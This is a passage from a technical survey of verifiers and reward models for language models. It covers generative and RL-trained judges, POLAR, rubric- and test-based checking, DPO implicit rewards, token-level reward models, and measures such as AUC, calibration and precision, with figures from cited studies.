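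These labels record whether a particular policy can finish from a given point, not whether the step is valid. A strong policy may notice and repair a mistake, so the faulty step gets a high label, while a weak policy may fail after a sound step. Formal verification tools avoid this problem where they apply, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that some researchers now train step-level verifiers on the tools' output. It also argues for replacing the learned judge with program checks, which test whether each operation's inputs and outputs have the declared types. These checks need no step labels, but they can pass a step that is the wrong one to take.

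Steps are harder to label outside mathematics. In question answering with a search engine, for instance, a step can be logically sound but unsupported by the retrieved passages. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains its step-level verifier to judge both soundness and support.

### Verdicts in words

A score head doesn't use a language model's ability to write. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trained models to give the verdict as text instead. In the simplest version, the verifier reads a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The loss is −log p(Yes) after a correct solution and −log p(No) after a wrong one, and the score is the probability of "Yes". This loss is close to the score head's cross-entropy, except that the probabilities cover the model's whole vocabulary. Because the model can still write, developers can train it on solving and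 judging together. Zhang and colleagues did this by default, adding a weighted loss for producing correct solutions.

In the fuller version, the verifier writes out its reasoning before answering, so it must be trained on examples of such reasoning. For school mathematics, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write the checks and kept those that ended in the right verdict. This filter is weak by itself, because a check with worthless reasoning can still reach the right verdict half the time by guessing between the two options. They therefore gave Gemini a reference solution to use while writing the checks. They did not give it to the verifier, so that training would match the conditions of later use.

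Reasoning can help a verifier catch errors that a score head misses. In one of their examples, a problem gives the price of two streaming subscriptions as $10 each, but the solution treats $10 as the total for both. A score head rated the solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the total, found the discrepancy and rated the solution 0.0015.

Written checks can also contain mistakes, and two checks of the same solution may disagree. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample 32 checks of each solution and average the probability of "Yes". For one wrong solution to a competition problem, the average was 0.438, while the score head gave 0.827. Averaging improves the verdict and gives a finer score than a single confident yes or no.

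When a 9-billion-parameter verifier chose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions, the share of school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The same verifier, trained only on school problems, raised the score on competition problems from 28% to 44.6%. These gains are large, but if a written check is about as long as a solution, 32 checks take about as much compute as 32 more solutions, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to consider whether extra solutions would have helped more.

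### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

A verifier trained to imitate written checks learns to produce text that resembles them, whether or not the reasoning improves its verdicts. Reinforcement learning rewards correct verdicts and leaves the model to find reasoning that helps it reach them. Chen and colleagues describe verifier training as progressing from imitation to DPO and then to reinforcement learning.

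For J1, Whitehouse and colleagues used GRPO to train a judge that reads two answers, reasons in writing and names the better one. Such judges often change their verdict when the order of the answers changes, so the training includes each pair in both orders, and the judge receives one of its rewards only if it gets both right. A variant trained on the same pairs scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, so the order can't affect it. It is rewarded when the better answer in a pair gets the higher score.

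Comparing J1 with an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, is a useful test of the training method because EvalPlanner learned from the same 22,000 pairs through two rounds of DPO. On PPE, a benchmark of human preferences and of answers with known correctness, the 70-billion-parameter J1 was right 69.6% of the time and EvalPlanner 67.9%. At 8 billion parameters the gap was wider, 59.8% against 54.1%. On RewardBench, the larger J1 scored slightly lower than EvalPlanner, 93.3% against 93.8%. Compared with a 27-billion-parameter scalar reward model trained on 237,000 pairs, J1 was better at recognising correct answers (72.9% against 66.7%) and worse at predicting human preferences (66.3% against 68.3%). Written reasoning seems to help most when judging an answer requires working through a problem.

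In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a judge to provide rewards for one particular policy. The policy, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each of a set of hard-to-check mathematics problems. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the answers, and 18,774 examples remained after balancing. The judge, which had 32 billion parameters, then earned a reward of 1 whenever its score matched the label. Its training ran on 128 H200 graphics processors. The trained judge was a better source of rewards than GPT-OSS-120B prompted to do the same job.

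When a judge has a reference answer, a capable general model may be enough without special training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested this on 168 cases where the judge had to decide whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent. GPT-OSS-120B, with no special training, agreed with the correct labels in 95.24% of them, and the paper recommends general models over fine-tuned verifiers for this purpose. Without a reference answer, training can matter more than size. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a trained 7-billion-parameter verifier brought accuracy on hard problems to 53.4%, compared with 47.3% for a prompted 32-billion-parameter model.

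### Recognising which model wrote an output

All the methods so far need someone or something to say which outputs are good. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, start with a signal that needs no such labels. Their method, POLAR, takes the opening of a text and has one language model continue it twice and a different model continue it once. The reward model learns to score two continuations higher when they come from the same model:

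loss = −log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B₁))

Here A₁ and A₂ are the first model's continuations, B₁ is the second model's, and each score also depends on the opening text.

Authorship has no obvious connection with quality, but reinforcement learning supplies one. When training penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point, the best policy π* and the starting policy π₀ satisfy

r(y) = β log (π*(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant,

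where β sets the strength of the penalty. An output thus has a high reward if the ideal policy is much more likely to produce it than the current one. A model that can tell how closely an output resembles the work of some target policy can therefore serve as a reward model, provided that someone supplies an example of the target's work. In use, POLAR reads the task, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns a single score.

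The pre-training used 3.6 trillion tokens of text from 184 models, 78 of them checkpoints of a single model. Pre-training the 7-billion-parameter version took 912 H800 processors 175 hours, or about 160,000 processor-hours, not including the computation used to generate the text. People then ranked three outputs for each of 150,000 prompts. The best output served as the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the third.

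Dou and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy in several ways to find out which parts of the method mattered:

| Training of the policy | Average over 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 56.49 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 56.44 |
| Ordinary reward model, same human rankings | 59.73 |
| Reward model that sees a reference, no pre-training | 60.76 |
| Full POLAR | 63.18 |

Access to a reference added 1.0 point and the pre-training another 2.4. Imitating the references directly gained nothing, so they were not useful merely as extra training data. On science and mathematics questions, POLAR picked the answer people prefer 81.0% of the time, against 54.8% for the best competitor. This advantage looks larger, but the comparison is less even because POLAR learned to use a reference and its competitors did not, although Dou and colleagues also tried putting the reference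 in the competitors' prompts and reported whichever result was better.

The method needs a reference answer for every training prompt, so it still requires some labelling work. In early experiments, a reference from a different problem with a similar line of reasoning also worked, but Dou and colleagues have not yet tested this systematically.

### Checklists and tests

Some verifiers mostly work in advance, deciding what to check before they see any candidate. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, an agent explores a software project and writes a rubric, a checklist for the particular change the project needs. The verifier then scores each proposed change against the rubric without running the code. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, choosing among candidates this way solved 54.2% of tasks with one policy and 40.6% with another, both at least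 3.5 percentage points above the strongest alternative. Without the exploration, the criteria were less specific to the project and more ambiguous.

One exploration serves all the candidates, and a person can read the checklist to see why a candidate failed. The rubrics also flagged problems that the project's own tests did not cover. But if the checklist omits a requirement, no candidate is checked for it, so sampling more candidates won't reveal the omission.

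Generated tests give a more definite result, since a program either passes or fails, but the tests themselves can be bad. For *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) built a collection of programming problems with about 25 generated tests each, and checked the tests against programs that people had submitted. They kept a problem only if its tests accepted more than 90% of the correct programs and rejected more than 90% of the wrong ones, so nearly one wrong program in ten could still pass. Tests are also hard to write for open-ended tasks, where it may be unclear what the program should output, and running them requires a working environment for each project.

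### Where the wrong examples come from

Sampling answers from a policy and checking them is the easiest way to get wrong examples, and the mistakes are ones a model really makes. This works only when the answers can be checked. For open-ended requests, Whitehouse and colleagues had a model alter the user's instruction and answer the altered version. Their judge, J1, learned to reject the resulting answer, which was fluent but addressed a slightly different question, in favour of the answer to the original. This teaches a judge to detect whether an answer fits the request, but probably less about factual errors in an answer that does fit.

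A stronger model can also provide the labels. For agents that work in a computer terminal, *Mid-Harness* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol to compare pairs and write a rationale, scores and a preference for each. Filtering left 117,631 training examples, but they come from only 244 tasks, so the verifier trains on many intermediate states of the same problems.

Wrong examples from one policy may not prepare a verifier for another. The policy in the fraction problem mostly goes wrong when it multiplies out brackets, so a verifier trained on its solutions could do well by checking only that line. It would then accept wrong answers from a second policy that expands brackets perfectly but misreads the question, as in attempt H. The verifier might also learn clues unrelated to mathematics. If the first policy's wrong solutions tend to be long, length predicts errors, but this clue fails on a policy whose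 wrong solutions are short. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier worked well on a large policy's solutions, which led them to suspect that verifiers often rely on coarse signs to separate a given policy's right and wrong answers.

Mixing policies carelessly can make this worse. If most of the correct examples come from a strong model and most of the wrong ones from a weak model, the verifier can score well by recognising which model wrote each example. Venkatkrishna and colleagues prevent this by taking all the programs in each comparison from the same model. POLAR, by contrast, deliberately trains this skill, and can do so because the verifier is given a reference that shows which model to look for.

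The geometry experiments give an idea of the size of the problem. A verifier trained on candidates for easy and medium problems raised accuracy on hard ones by 3.3 points over a majority vote. Adding candidates for hard problems to the training data increased the gain to 10.5 points. Training only on candidates for hard problems worked about as well on those problems but hurt results on the easier ones. These experiments varied the difficulty of the problems, not the policy, so they are only indirect evidence. Whitehouse and colleagues provide more direct evidence in their RLLM experiments, where judges trained on the policy's own answers produced better policies than judges trained on another model's.

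### Designs compared on the same data

Most published comparisons of verifier designs also change the data, the model size or both. Aletheia holds both fixed for verifiers that read programs without running them. Every verifier was trained for the same number of updates on the same 50,000 lists of two to five programs. Exactly one program in each list passed all its tests, and picking at random gives 32.1% accuracy. The full method was GRPO with written reasoning, and Venkatkrishna and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time: the reasoning, the use of the verifier's own wrong verdicts as negative examples, or the fresh sampling of verdicts during training.

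The value of each ingredient depended on the verifier's size. At 1.5 billion parameters, fresh sampling mattered most and written reasoning helped little. At 14 billion, written reasoning mattered most and fresh sampling helped little, while learning from wrong verdicts helped keep training stable. A 14-billion-parameter verifier trained with DPO on a fixed set of reasoned verdicts came close to the full method at 5.2 times lower cost. The full method was still worth using when the verifier had to judge programs from stronger models than those it had trained on, or programs edited to mislead it. Sampling several verdicts at inference brought modest gains but did not make up for leaving out any ingredient.

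In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a scalar reward model with a generative one. Both started from the same 3-billion-parameter model and were trained on the same human preferences. The generative model was clearly better at predicting which of two answers people would prefer, but most of this advantage disappeared when the two models supplied rewards for training a policy.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to how the judge's verdict is converted into a reward. Their reward was the probability that the judge preferred a sampled answer to a comparison answer from the same policy. After writing out its reasons, a judge is often nearly certain. If it prefers six of eight answers to the comparison answer, all six get a reward close to 1, and GRPO reinforces the best and the worst of them almost equally. To fix this, they have the judge compare the sampled answers with one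 another. Each answer's reward is its number of wins, so the best of eight gets 7 and the next best gets 6.

Using these rankings instead of probabilities as rewards raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat, from 35.8% to 41.3%, and its accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, from 52.9% to 57.3%. The improvement supports the proposed explanation, since it came from using the judge differently. But part of it may come from extra computation, because ranking a group takes more comparisons and the method can repeat each comparison and take a majority vote.

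*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a result that fits the same explanation. It trained two kinds of judge with 4 billion parameters, one that reasons in writing and one that only answers, and used each to train a policy of the same size. On an Elo scale, which rates models by head-to-head comparisons, the answer-only judge's policy peaked at 961, while the reasoning judge's policy peaked at 803 and later fell to 501. Before the judges were trained, the reasoning judge produced the policy with the higher peak.

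## Using a model's own probabilities as a verifier

A policy trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) is also an implicit reward model, so it can score answers without a score head, a written verdict or further training. The score depends on how much DPO has raised an answer's probability, so computing it requires only the trained policy and a copy from before DPO.

### One network, two roles

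Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a shortcut through the two-stage method. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, set out the derivation:

1. The second stage looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus β times a penalty for diverging from a reference model (usually the policy's own starting point).
2. The best such policy is π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for task x add up to 1.
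3. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
4. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same task, so the term with Z(x) cancels.

The cancellation makes the method practical, because computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. The policy can now take the reward model's place in the Bradley–Terry loss. With y₁ as the preferred answer and y₂ as the rejected one,

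loss = −log σ(β log (π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log (π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)))

The implicit reward of an answer is β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Omitting Z(x) doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) notes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that the trained policy is the best policy for its own implicit reward, so training it further on that reward, with the same β and reference model, would not change it.

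### A high score for an answer the model almost never writes

Suppose a hard problem has one correct answer and one common wrong answer, and β is 0.1. The numbers are made up.

| Answer | Probability before training | Probability after training | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 10 | +0.23 |
| Wrong | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | −0.07 |

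The correct answer has become ten times as likely, so its reward is 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23. The implicit reward model ranks the two answers correctly. But the policy would need about 100 million attempts, on average, to produce the correct answer, and it would produce the wrong one a million times as often.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. An implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ, even if its policy is at most e^(δ/β) times more likely than the reference model to produce a correct answer. Multiplying the reference probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, gives such a policy. Rescaling changes every answer's log ratio by the same amount, so the margin is still exactly δ. If correct answers become exponentially rarer as problems get larger, increasing their probability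 by a fixed factor won't make the policy a usable solver.

But the factor can be very large. With β at 0.01, the value in most of the paper's experiments, a margin of 0.2 gives e^20, or about 485 million. A policy that kept this margin over every possible wrong answer would have to raise the odds of a correct answer by at least that factor. The theorem shows that a policy can judge answers well without generating them well, but not if it keeps a large enough margin over all wrong answers.

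Razin and colleagues designed the Hamiltonian cycle experiment to test this. They generated 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs, each with ten points and at least one Hamiltonian cycle. From the same language model, Pythia-1B, they trained an implicit reward model and an explicit one, which is an ordinary reward model with a score head. The implicit model judged slightly more accurately (99.3% against 98.0%) but could not generate a valid cycle.

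The implicit model wrote only one answer for each training and test graph. Ten points have about 3.6 million orderings, and any one cycle accounts for only 20 of them, so guessing would almost never work. One attempt per graph can't rule out a very small success rate, but it does show that the model was far better at judging than at solving.

### Why rewording lowers the score

Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of implicit reward models, their reliance on particular words, to how they compute a score. An explicit model instead applies its score head to the network's internal representation of the answer. In a simplified analysis with fixed representations, training on a pair raises the score of any new answer whose representation is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's. Since these representations tend to capture meaning, training also tends to raise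 the score of a reworded version of a good answer.

An implicit model scores the words themselves. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so making "yes" more likely leaves less probability for alternatives such as "certainly". Training on one good answer can therefore lower the score of another that means the same thing. Razin and colleagues prove that, for single-token answers, an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens that weren't in its training data, while an explicit model can do better if its representations are well organised.

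In an extreme case from a small experiment, models learned to prefer four replies expressing agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", to four expressing disagreement. Both the explicit and the implicit models ranked these replies perfectly on new prompts. When the replies were reworded, with phrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%. That is much worse than guessing, so training had led the implicit models to prefer the reworded disagreement.

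The main experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 2,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the test answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
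| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit models were more accurate than the implicit models on all four chat sets, but changing the wording didn't widen the gap. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by 6 to 7 points, and translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy more than the implicit models'. The gap already existed on the original test answers. Razin and colleagues attribute this initial gap to wording too, since new answers from the same dataset differ from the training answers mainly on the surface. This is plausible, but the chat results don't establish it.

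Training on mathematics gives stronger evidence, because the explicit and implicit models performed about equally well on their training dataset, RewardMATH. Both scored about 97% on new pairs from it, but on RewardBench's mathematics questions the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. The two datasets may differ in more than wording.

Razin and colleagues also tested whether the reference model caused the pattern, and removing it changed nothing. A generative verifier, which is given the answer and scores it by the probability of "Yes", behaved much like the explicit models. So the weakness is specific to scoring an answer by the probability of its own words, and doesn't extend to every use of a language model's probabilities for judging answers.

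The mathematics and code results in the table are harder to explain. Implicit models trained on chat beat explicit ones by 22 points on one mathematics set and by 8 on code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. On a later benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), explicit models scored higher throughout. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO averaged 55.4 as an implicit reward model, while four explicit models of similar size averaged between 61.9 and 70.0. The models also had different training data, so the gap may not be due to design alone.

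### Ranking answers by raw probability

Computing the implicit reward requires the reference model, which developers don't always release. When it is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* sets the reference probability to 1, so the score depends only on the policy's own probability. In the worked example, the wrong answer would rank first under that score.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often preference-trained policies give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one of them, Zephyr-7B-DPO gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 42% of pairs, or 54% after adjusting for length. Length matters because every extra token lowers an answer's probability, and people often prefer longer answers. The models fell far short of what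 perfect training would achieve, typically 98% or 99% for Zephyr, depending on β.

DPO rarely corrected a ranking that was wrong to begin with. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked training pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. They prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is at most

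−log σ(βc), where c = log (π_ref(rejected) / π_ref(preferred))

In the worked example, the reference model made the wrong answer 20 million times more likely than the correct one, so c is 16.8. Training lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.55, which is enough for the implicit reward to rank the answers correctly. Ranking them correctly by probability would require a loss of 0.17. The loss can also fall without the preferred answer becoming more likely, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports that this happens late in DPO training and argues that it makes DPO a poor fit for reasoning tasks, where the policy has to produce the correct answer.

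The low ranking accuracies thus measure the policies, not how well the implicit reward works. Chen, Malladi and colleagues consider the policy's ranking more important in practice because users receive samples from the policy. But ranking accuracy is an imperfect guide to the quality of those samples. Early in training, it rose together with the win rate (the share of comparisons the policy won), but later it kept rising while the win rate fell.

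Yang and colleagues examine the best possible policy. In the example, it would still favour the wrong answer unless the correct one's true reward were at least 1.68 higher, so people would have to prefer the correct answer about 84% of the time. They conclude that DPO and the two-stage method pursue the same objective only when the reward gap is large enough for every pair, and they propose a constraint that pushes the policy to favour the preferred answer outright. This conclusion seems too strong, because the formula for the reward in step 3 holds whichever answer the best policy favours, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues derive the same ideal policy for both methods. The best policy can therefore favour the wrong answer under either method.

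Another response was to give less weight to the pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly, instead of concentrating on them as DPO does. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this and raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2 from 47.5% to 49.8%. Giving those pairs more weight did worse than ordinary DPO, but that adjustment was much stronger, so this isn't a fair comparison. *FocalPO* also concerns a different kind of misranking from the one in the 2024 experiments. Before DPO begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and there are no wrong rankings to correct.

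Developers can also read a model's probability for an answer as its confidence that the answer is correct. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in several ways on the same data and found that imitation produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. On two of the tasks, the rejected answer in every DPO pair was an empty string, so the DPO result may not hold when the rejected answers are realistic mistakes.

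### Scoring individual tokens

The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward splits into a score for each token:

reward of token t = β log (π(token t | text so far) / π_ref(token t | text so far))

DPO training constrains only the total reward, so the per-token rewards may not be a reliable step-level verifier, even though they are available without extra training. A total of 2 could come from one decisive calculation or from many small rewards spread over punctuation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, show an arithmetic solution in which line breaks got the largest rewards, while the amounts of money that decided the answer got little. They argue that generating text conflicts with assigning rewards, since a model can be confident about a wrong token, and that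 dividing by the reference probability can produce extreme scores.

Their alternative, Q-RM, is a separate model that gives each token a score Z without having to generate text. It learns from ordinary preference pairs, with

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β × (average Z over y₁ − average Z over y₂) − γ)

where γ is a fixed offset. Under some simplifying assumptions, Z tracks the total reward that can be expected after choosing a token, known in reinforcement learning as the Q-function. A training algorithm can therefore use it directly to decide which tokens to make more likely.

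Chen, Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with proximal policy optimisation, using 70-billion-parameter reward models that were all trained on the same data. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Source of rewards | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 63.1 | 27.6 |
| One score per answer | 66.3 | 27.2 |
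| DPO token scores | 68.7 | 27.4 |
| Q-RM token scores | 72.2 | 33.0 |

DPO's token scores helped on school problems but not on competition problems, where only Q-RM brought a clear gain. But Q-RM was less accurate than the other two reward models at ranking whole answers to school problems. Its advantage may not come from separating reward from generation, because Q-RM also drops the reference model, averages over length and adds an offset. Chen, Yang and colleagues did not test it for selecting answers at inference time.

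*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the Q-RM work, keeps the log ratio but changes its training target. It trains the average log ratio up to each token to predict whether the finished answer will be correct. Every part of a solution therefore gets the final answer's label, as in the token-level verifier of Cobbe and colleagues. The table compares the methods' F1 scores (higher is better) on ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can locate errors in mathematical reasoning.

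| Starting model | DPO token scores | Q-RM | Log ratio trained at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

The retrained log ratio did at least as well as Q-RM with every starting model, which weakens the case that reward and generation need separate models. The differences were much smaller in best-of-N selection, where DPO's scores came within 2 points of the new method on average for each model. Selection uses only each answer's total score, which DPO does train. The token scores matter more when they guide a policy's training. For Qwen3-0.6B, adding DPO's token scores to a reward for correct final answers lowered average math accuracy from 14.5% to 14.0%, while adding the retrained scores raised it to 16.3%.

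## Measuring whether a verifier can tell right from wrong

Two verifiers can swap places in a test of discrimination, depending on the measure and on which wrong outputs the test includes.

### Five measures

The table shows five common measures for the eight attempts at the fraction problem. The two correct attempts scored 0.92 and 0.41, and the six wrong ones scored between 0.08 and 0.71.

| Measure | Definition | On the eight attempts | What it misses |
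|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of correct–wrong pairs for the same task in which the correct output scores higher | 10 of 12 pairs, or 83% | Whether scores for different tasks are comparable |
| AUC | The same share over all correct–wrong pairs in the collection, across tasks | 83% (there is only one task) | Where to set the threshold, and rare errors at the top of the ranking |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the true positive and true negative rates | 58% at a threshold of 0.5, 83% at 0.4 | Which kind of error the verifier makes |
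| Calibration error | Average gap between the scores and the share correct, among outputs with similar scores | 0.17 with two groups | Whether the verifier separates right from wrong at all |
| Precision | Share of accepted outputs that are correct | 33% at a threshold of 0.5, 50% at 0.4 | Correct outputs that the verifier rejects |

Pairwise accuracy and AUC can differ when there are several tasks. Suppose a verifier scores the correct answer to an easy question 0.9 and the wrong answer 0.8, and scores the correct answer to a hard question 0.3 and the wrong answer 0.2. Its pairwise accuracy is 100% because the correct answer scores higher on each question, but its AUC is 75% because the correct answer to the hard question scores below the wrong answer to the easy one. This difference matters for a developer who wants one acceptance threshold for all questions, but not for best-of-N selection.

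A verifier with a high AUC can also still make the errors that matter most in selection. If it scores one correct answer above 99 of 100 wrong ones, its AUC is 99%, but best-of-N selection returns the one wrong answer that scored higher.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct outputs a verifier accepts and the share of wrong outputs it rejects, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 50%, whatever the share of correct outputs. But a verifier that accepts 95% of correct outputs and 45% of wrong ones scores 75%, the same as one that accepts 55% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, even though the first accepts nine times as many wrong outputs.

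The calibration error in the table comes from splitting the attempts at a score of 0.5 and comparing each group's average score with the fraction that is correct. The three attempts above 0.5 have an average score of 0.73, but only one is correct, a gap of 0.39. The five below 0.5 have an average score of 0.24, and one is correct, a gap of 0.04. Weighting the gaps by group size gives 0.17. A verifier that scored all eight attempts at 0.25 would have no calibration error, because a quarter of them are correct, but it would be useless for choosing among them. Halving every score changes the calibration error but not the AUC.

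### Precision and the share of correct candidates

If p is the share of candidates that are correct, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct outputs and 12.6% of incorrect ones, and it judges 1,000 candidates from a strong policy and 1,000 from a weak one.

| Correct candidates | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision |
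|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | 320 | 76 | 81% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 40 | 120 | 25% |

The verifier has the same error rates in both rows. The weak policy produces so many wrong candidates that three of every four the verifier accepts are wrong. Restoring precision to 81% would require cutting the false positive rate from 12.6% to about 1%.

A developer can therefore measure T and F on a balanced collection, then calculate the precision for whatever share of correct candidates they expect. This assumes that T and F stay the same, but they may change if harder tasks also make mistakes less obvious.

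### One frozen set of candidates

Verifiers are hard to compare if each one judges a different policy's outputs. One may have higher precision only because its policy is right more often, or a lower rejection rate because its policy makes subtler mistakes. Running every verifier on the same fixed set of labelled candidates avoids this problem.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for a coding agent and is the source of the 80% and 12.6% rates. The agent repairs reported bugs in software projects by writing a patch and a test. The test is the verifier, and it accepts the patches that pass it. The patch and test often reflect the same misunderstanding of the bug, so a patch that doesn't work still passes. Before training, the median test contained no assertions, which are the lines that check for a particular result.

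Mohsin and colleagues added a reward for tests that catch wrong patches. It works as follows:

1. For each bug, the agent makes six attempts, each with a patch and a test.
2. A program and a separate language model make altered versions of each patch, known as mutants, with faults such as a wrong boundary value or a reversed condition.
3. The benchmark's own tests, which the agent never sees, weed out any mutants that still work. The agent's other failed patches for the same bug join the remaining mutants.
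4. The agent's test runs on all these wrong patches. It gets credit for catching one only if an assertion fails, and a crash earns nothing.

The verification reward is then

share of wrong patches caught + 0.5 if the test catches all of them − a penalty for a wrong verdict

The penalty is 0.5 for accepting a wrong patch and 0.25 for rejecting a correct one. A test that catches six of eight wrong patches but accepts the agent's own faulty patch earns 0.75 − 0.5, or 0.25. A test that catches all eight and gives the right verdict on the agent's patch earns the maximum of 1.5. A correct patch earns 3 points, which outweighs the rest of the reward, so the agent can't do better by writing a good test for a bad patch. Individual assertions that catch a mutant earn a further bonus, but those that catch the same mutant share the credit, which makes repeated checks less worthwhile.

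The agent, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model, trained on 230 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, with the other 270 kept for evaluation. The frozen bank contained wrong patches from several models along with correct alternatives. The table gives the results in percent.

| Training of the verifier | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 68.0 | 69.0 |
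| Supervised (imitating earlier repairs) | 73.0 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
| Supervised, then rewards for correct patches only | 78.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| Supervised, then the full reward | 87.4 | 80.0 | 83.7 |

Both rates rose, so the training did not simply make the verifier stricter. Rewarding correct patches alone produced about a third of the improvement in rejection over the supervised model, which suggests learning to repair code helped somewhat with judging it. The rest came from rewarding the tests.

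Mohsin and colleagues also report that the full reward raised precision from 26.8% to 41.7%. At the error rates in the table, precision would be 41.7% only if about one candidate in ten were correct. The trained agent solves 43.0% of bugs on its first attempt, and if that share of candidates were correct, the same error rates would give a precision of about 83%. The reported figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an accepted patch from this agent would be right.

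The frozen bank also helps interpret the agent's results on its own candidates. When each agent made eight attempts per bug and its verifier chose one, the chosen patch was correct on 33.5% of bugs before training, 38.5% after supervised training and 50.5% after the full reward. The share of bugs with at least one correct attempt rose from 46.7% to 51.1% and then 60.7%. Dividing the first percentage by the second at each stage gives the verifier's success rate on those bugs, which rose from 0.72 to 0.75 and then 0.83. Picking at random would have given 0.56, 0.59 and 0.59. The small gain from supervised training could come entirely from easier sets of candidates, while the later gain came from better selection.

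In a separate experiment, Mohsin and colleagues tested each combination of trained and untrained patch writer and verifier. With both untrained, the system solved 31.9% of bugs. Training only the verifier raised this to 36.5%, training only the patch writer raised it to 38.5%, and training both raised it to 43.0%. The gain from training both was almost exactly the sum of the two separate gains.

All these labels depend on the benchmark's tests, so a patch that passes them but fails in some other situation still counts as correct.

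### How the wrong answers change the result

A verifier trained on artificial mistakes may not recognise real ones. Mohsin and colleagues tested this on wrong patches that were progressively less like the mutants used in training. The table gives the percentage of these patches that each verifier rejected.

| Source of the wrong patches | No training | Supervised | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
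| Familiar kinds of mutant | 72 | 80 | 91 |
| Kinds of mutant left out of training | 64 | 73 | 84 |
| Mutants from a model left out of training | 58 | 68 | 79 |
| Natural errors by independent models | 51 | 62 | 74 |

On natural errors, the fully trained verifier accepted 26% of wrong patches, nearly three times the rate on familiar mutants, and 78% of correct ones. At those rates, precision would be 67% if 40% of candidates were correct and 14% if 5% were. The main bank also contained natural errors, and the verifier rejected 87.4% of them, so the rejection rate seems to vary considerably with the models that made the mistakes.

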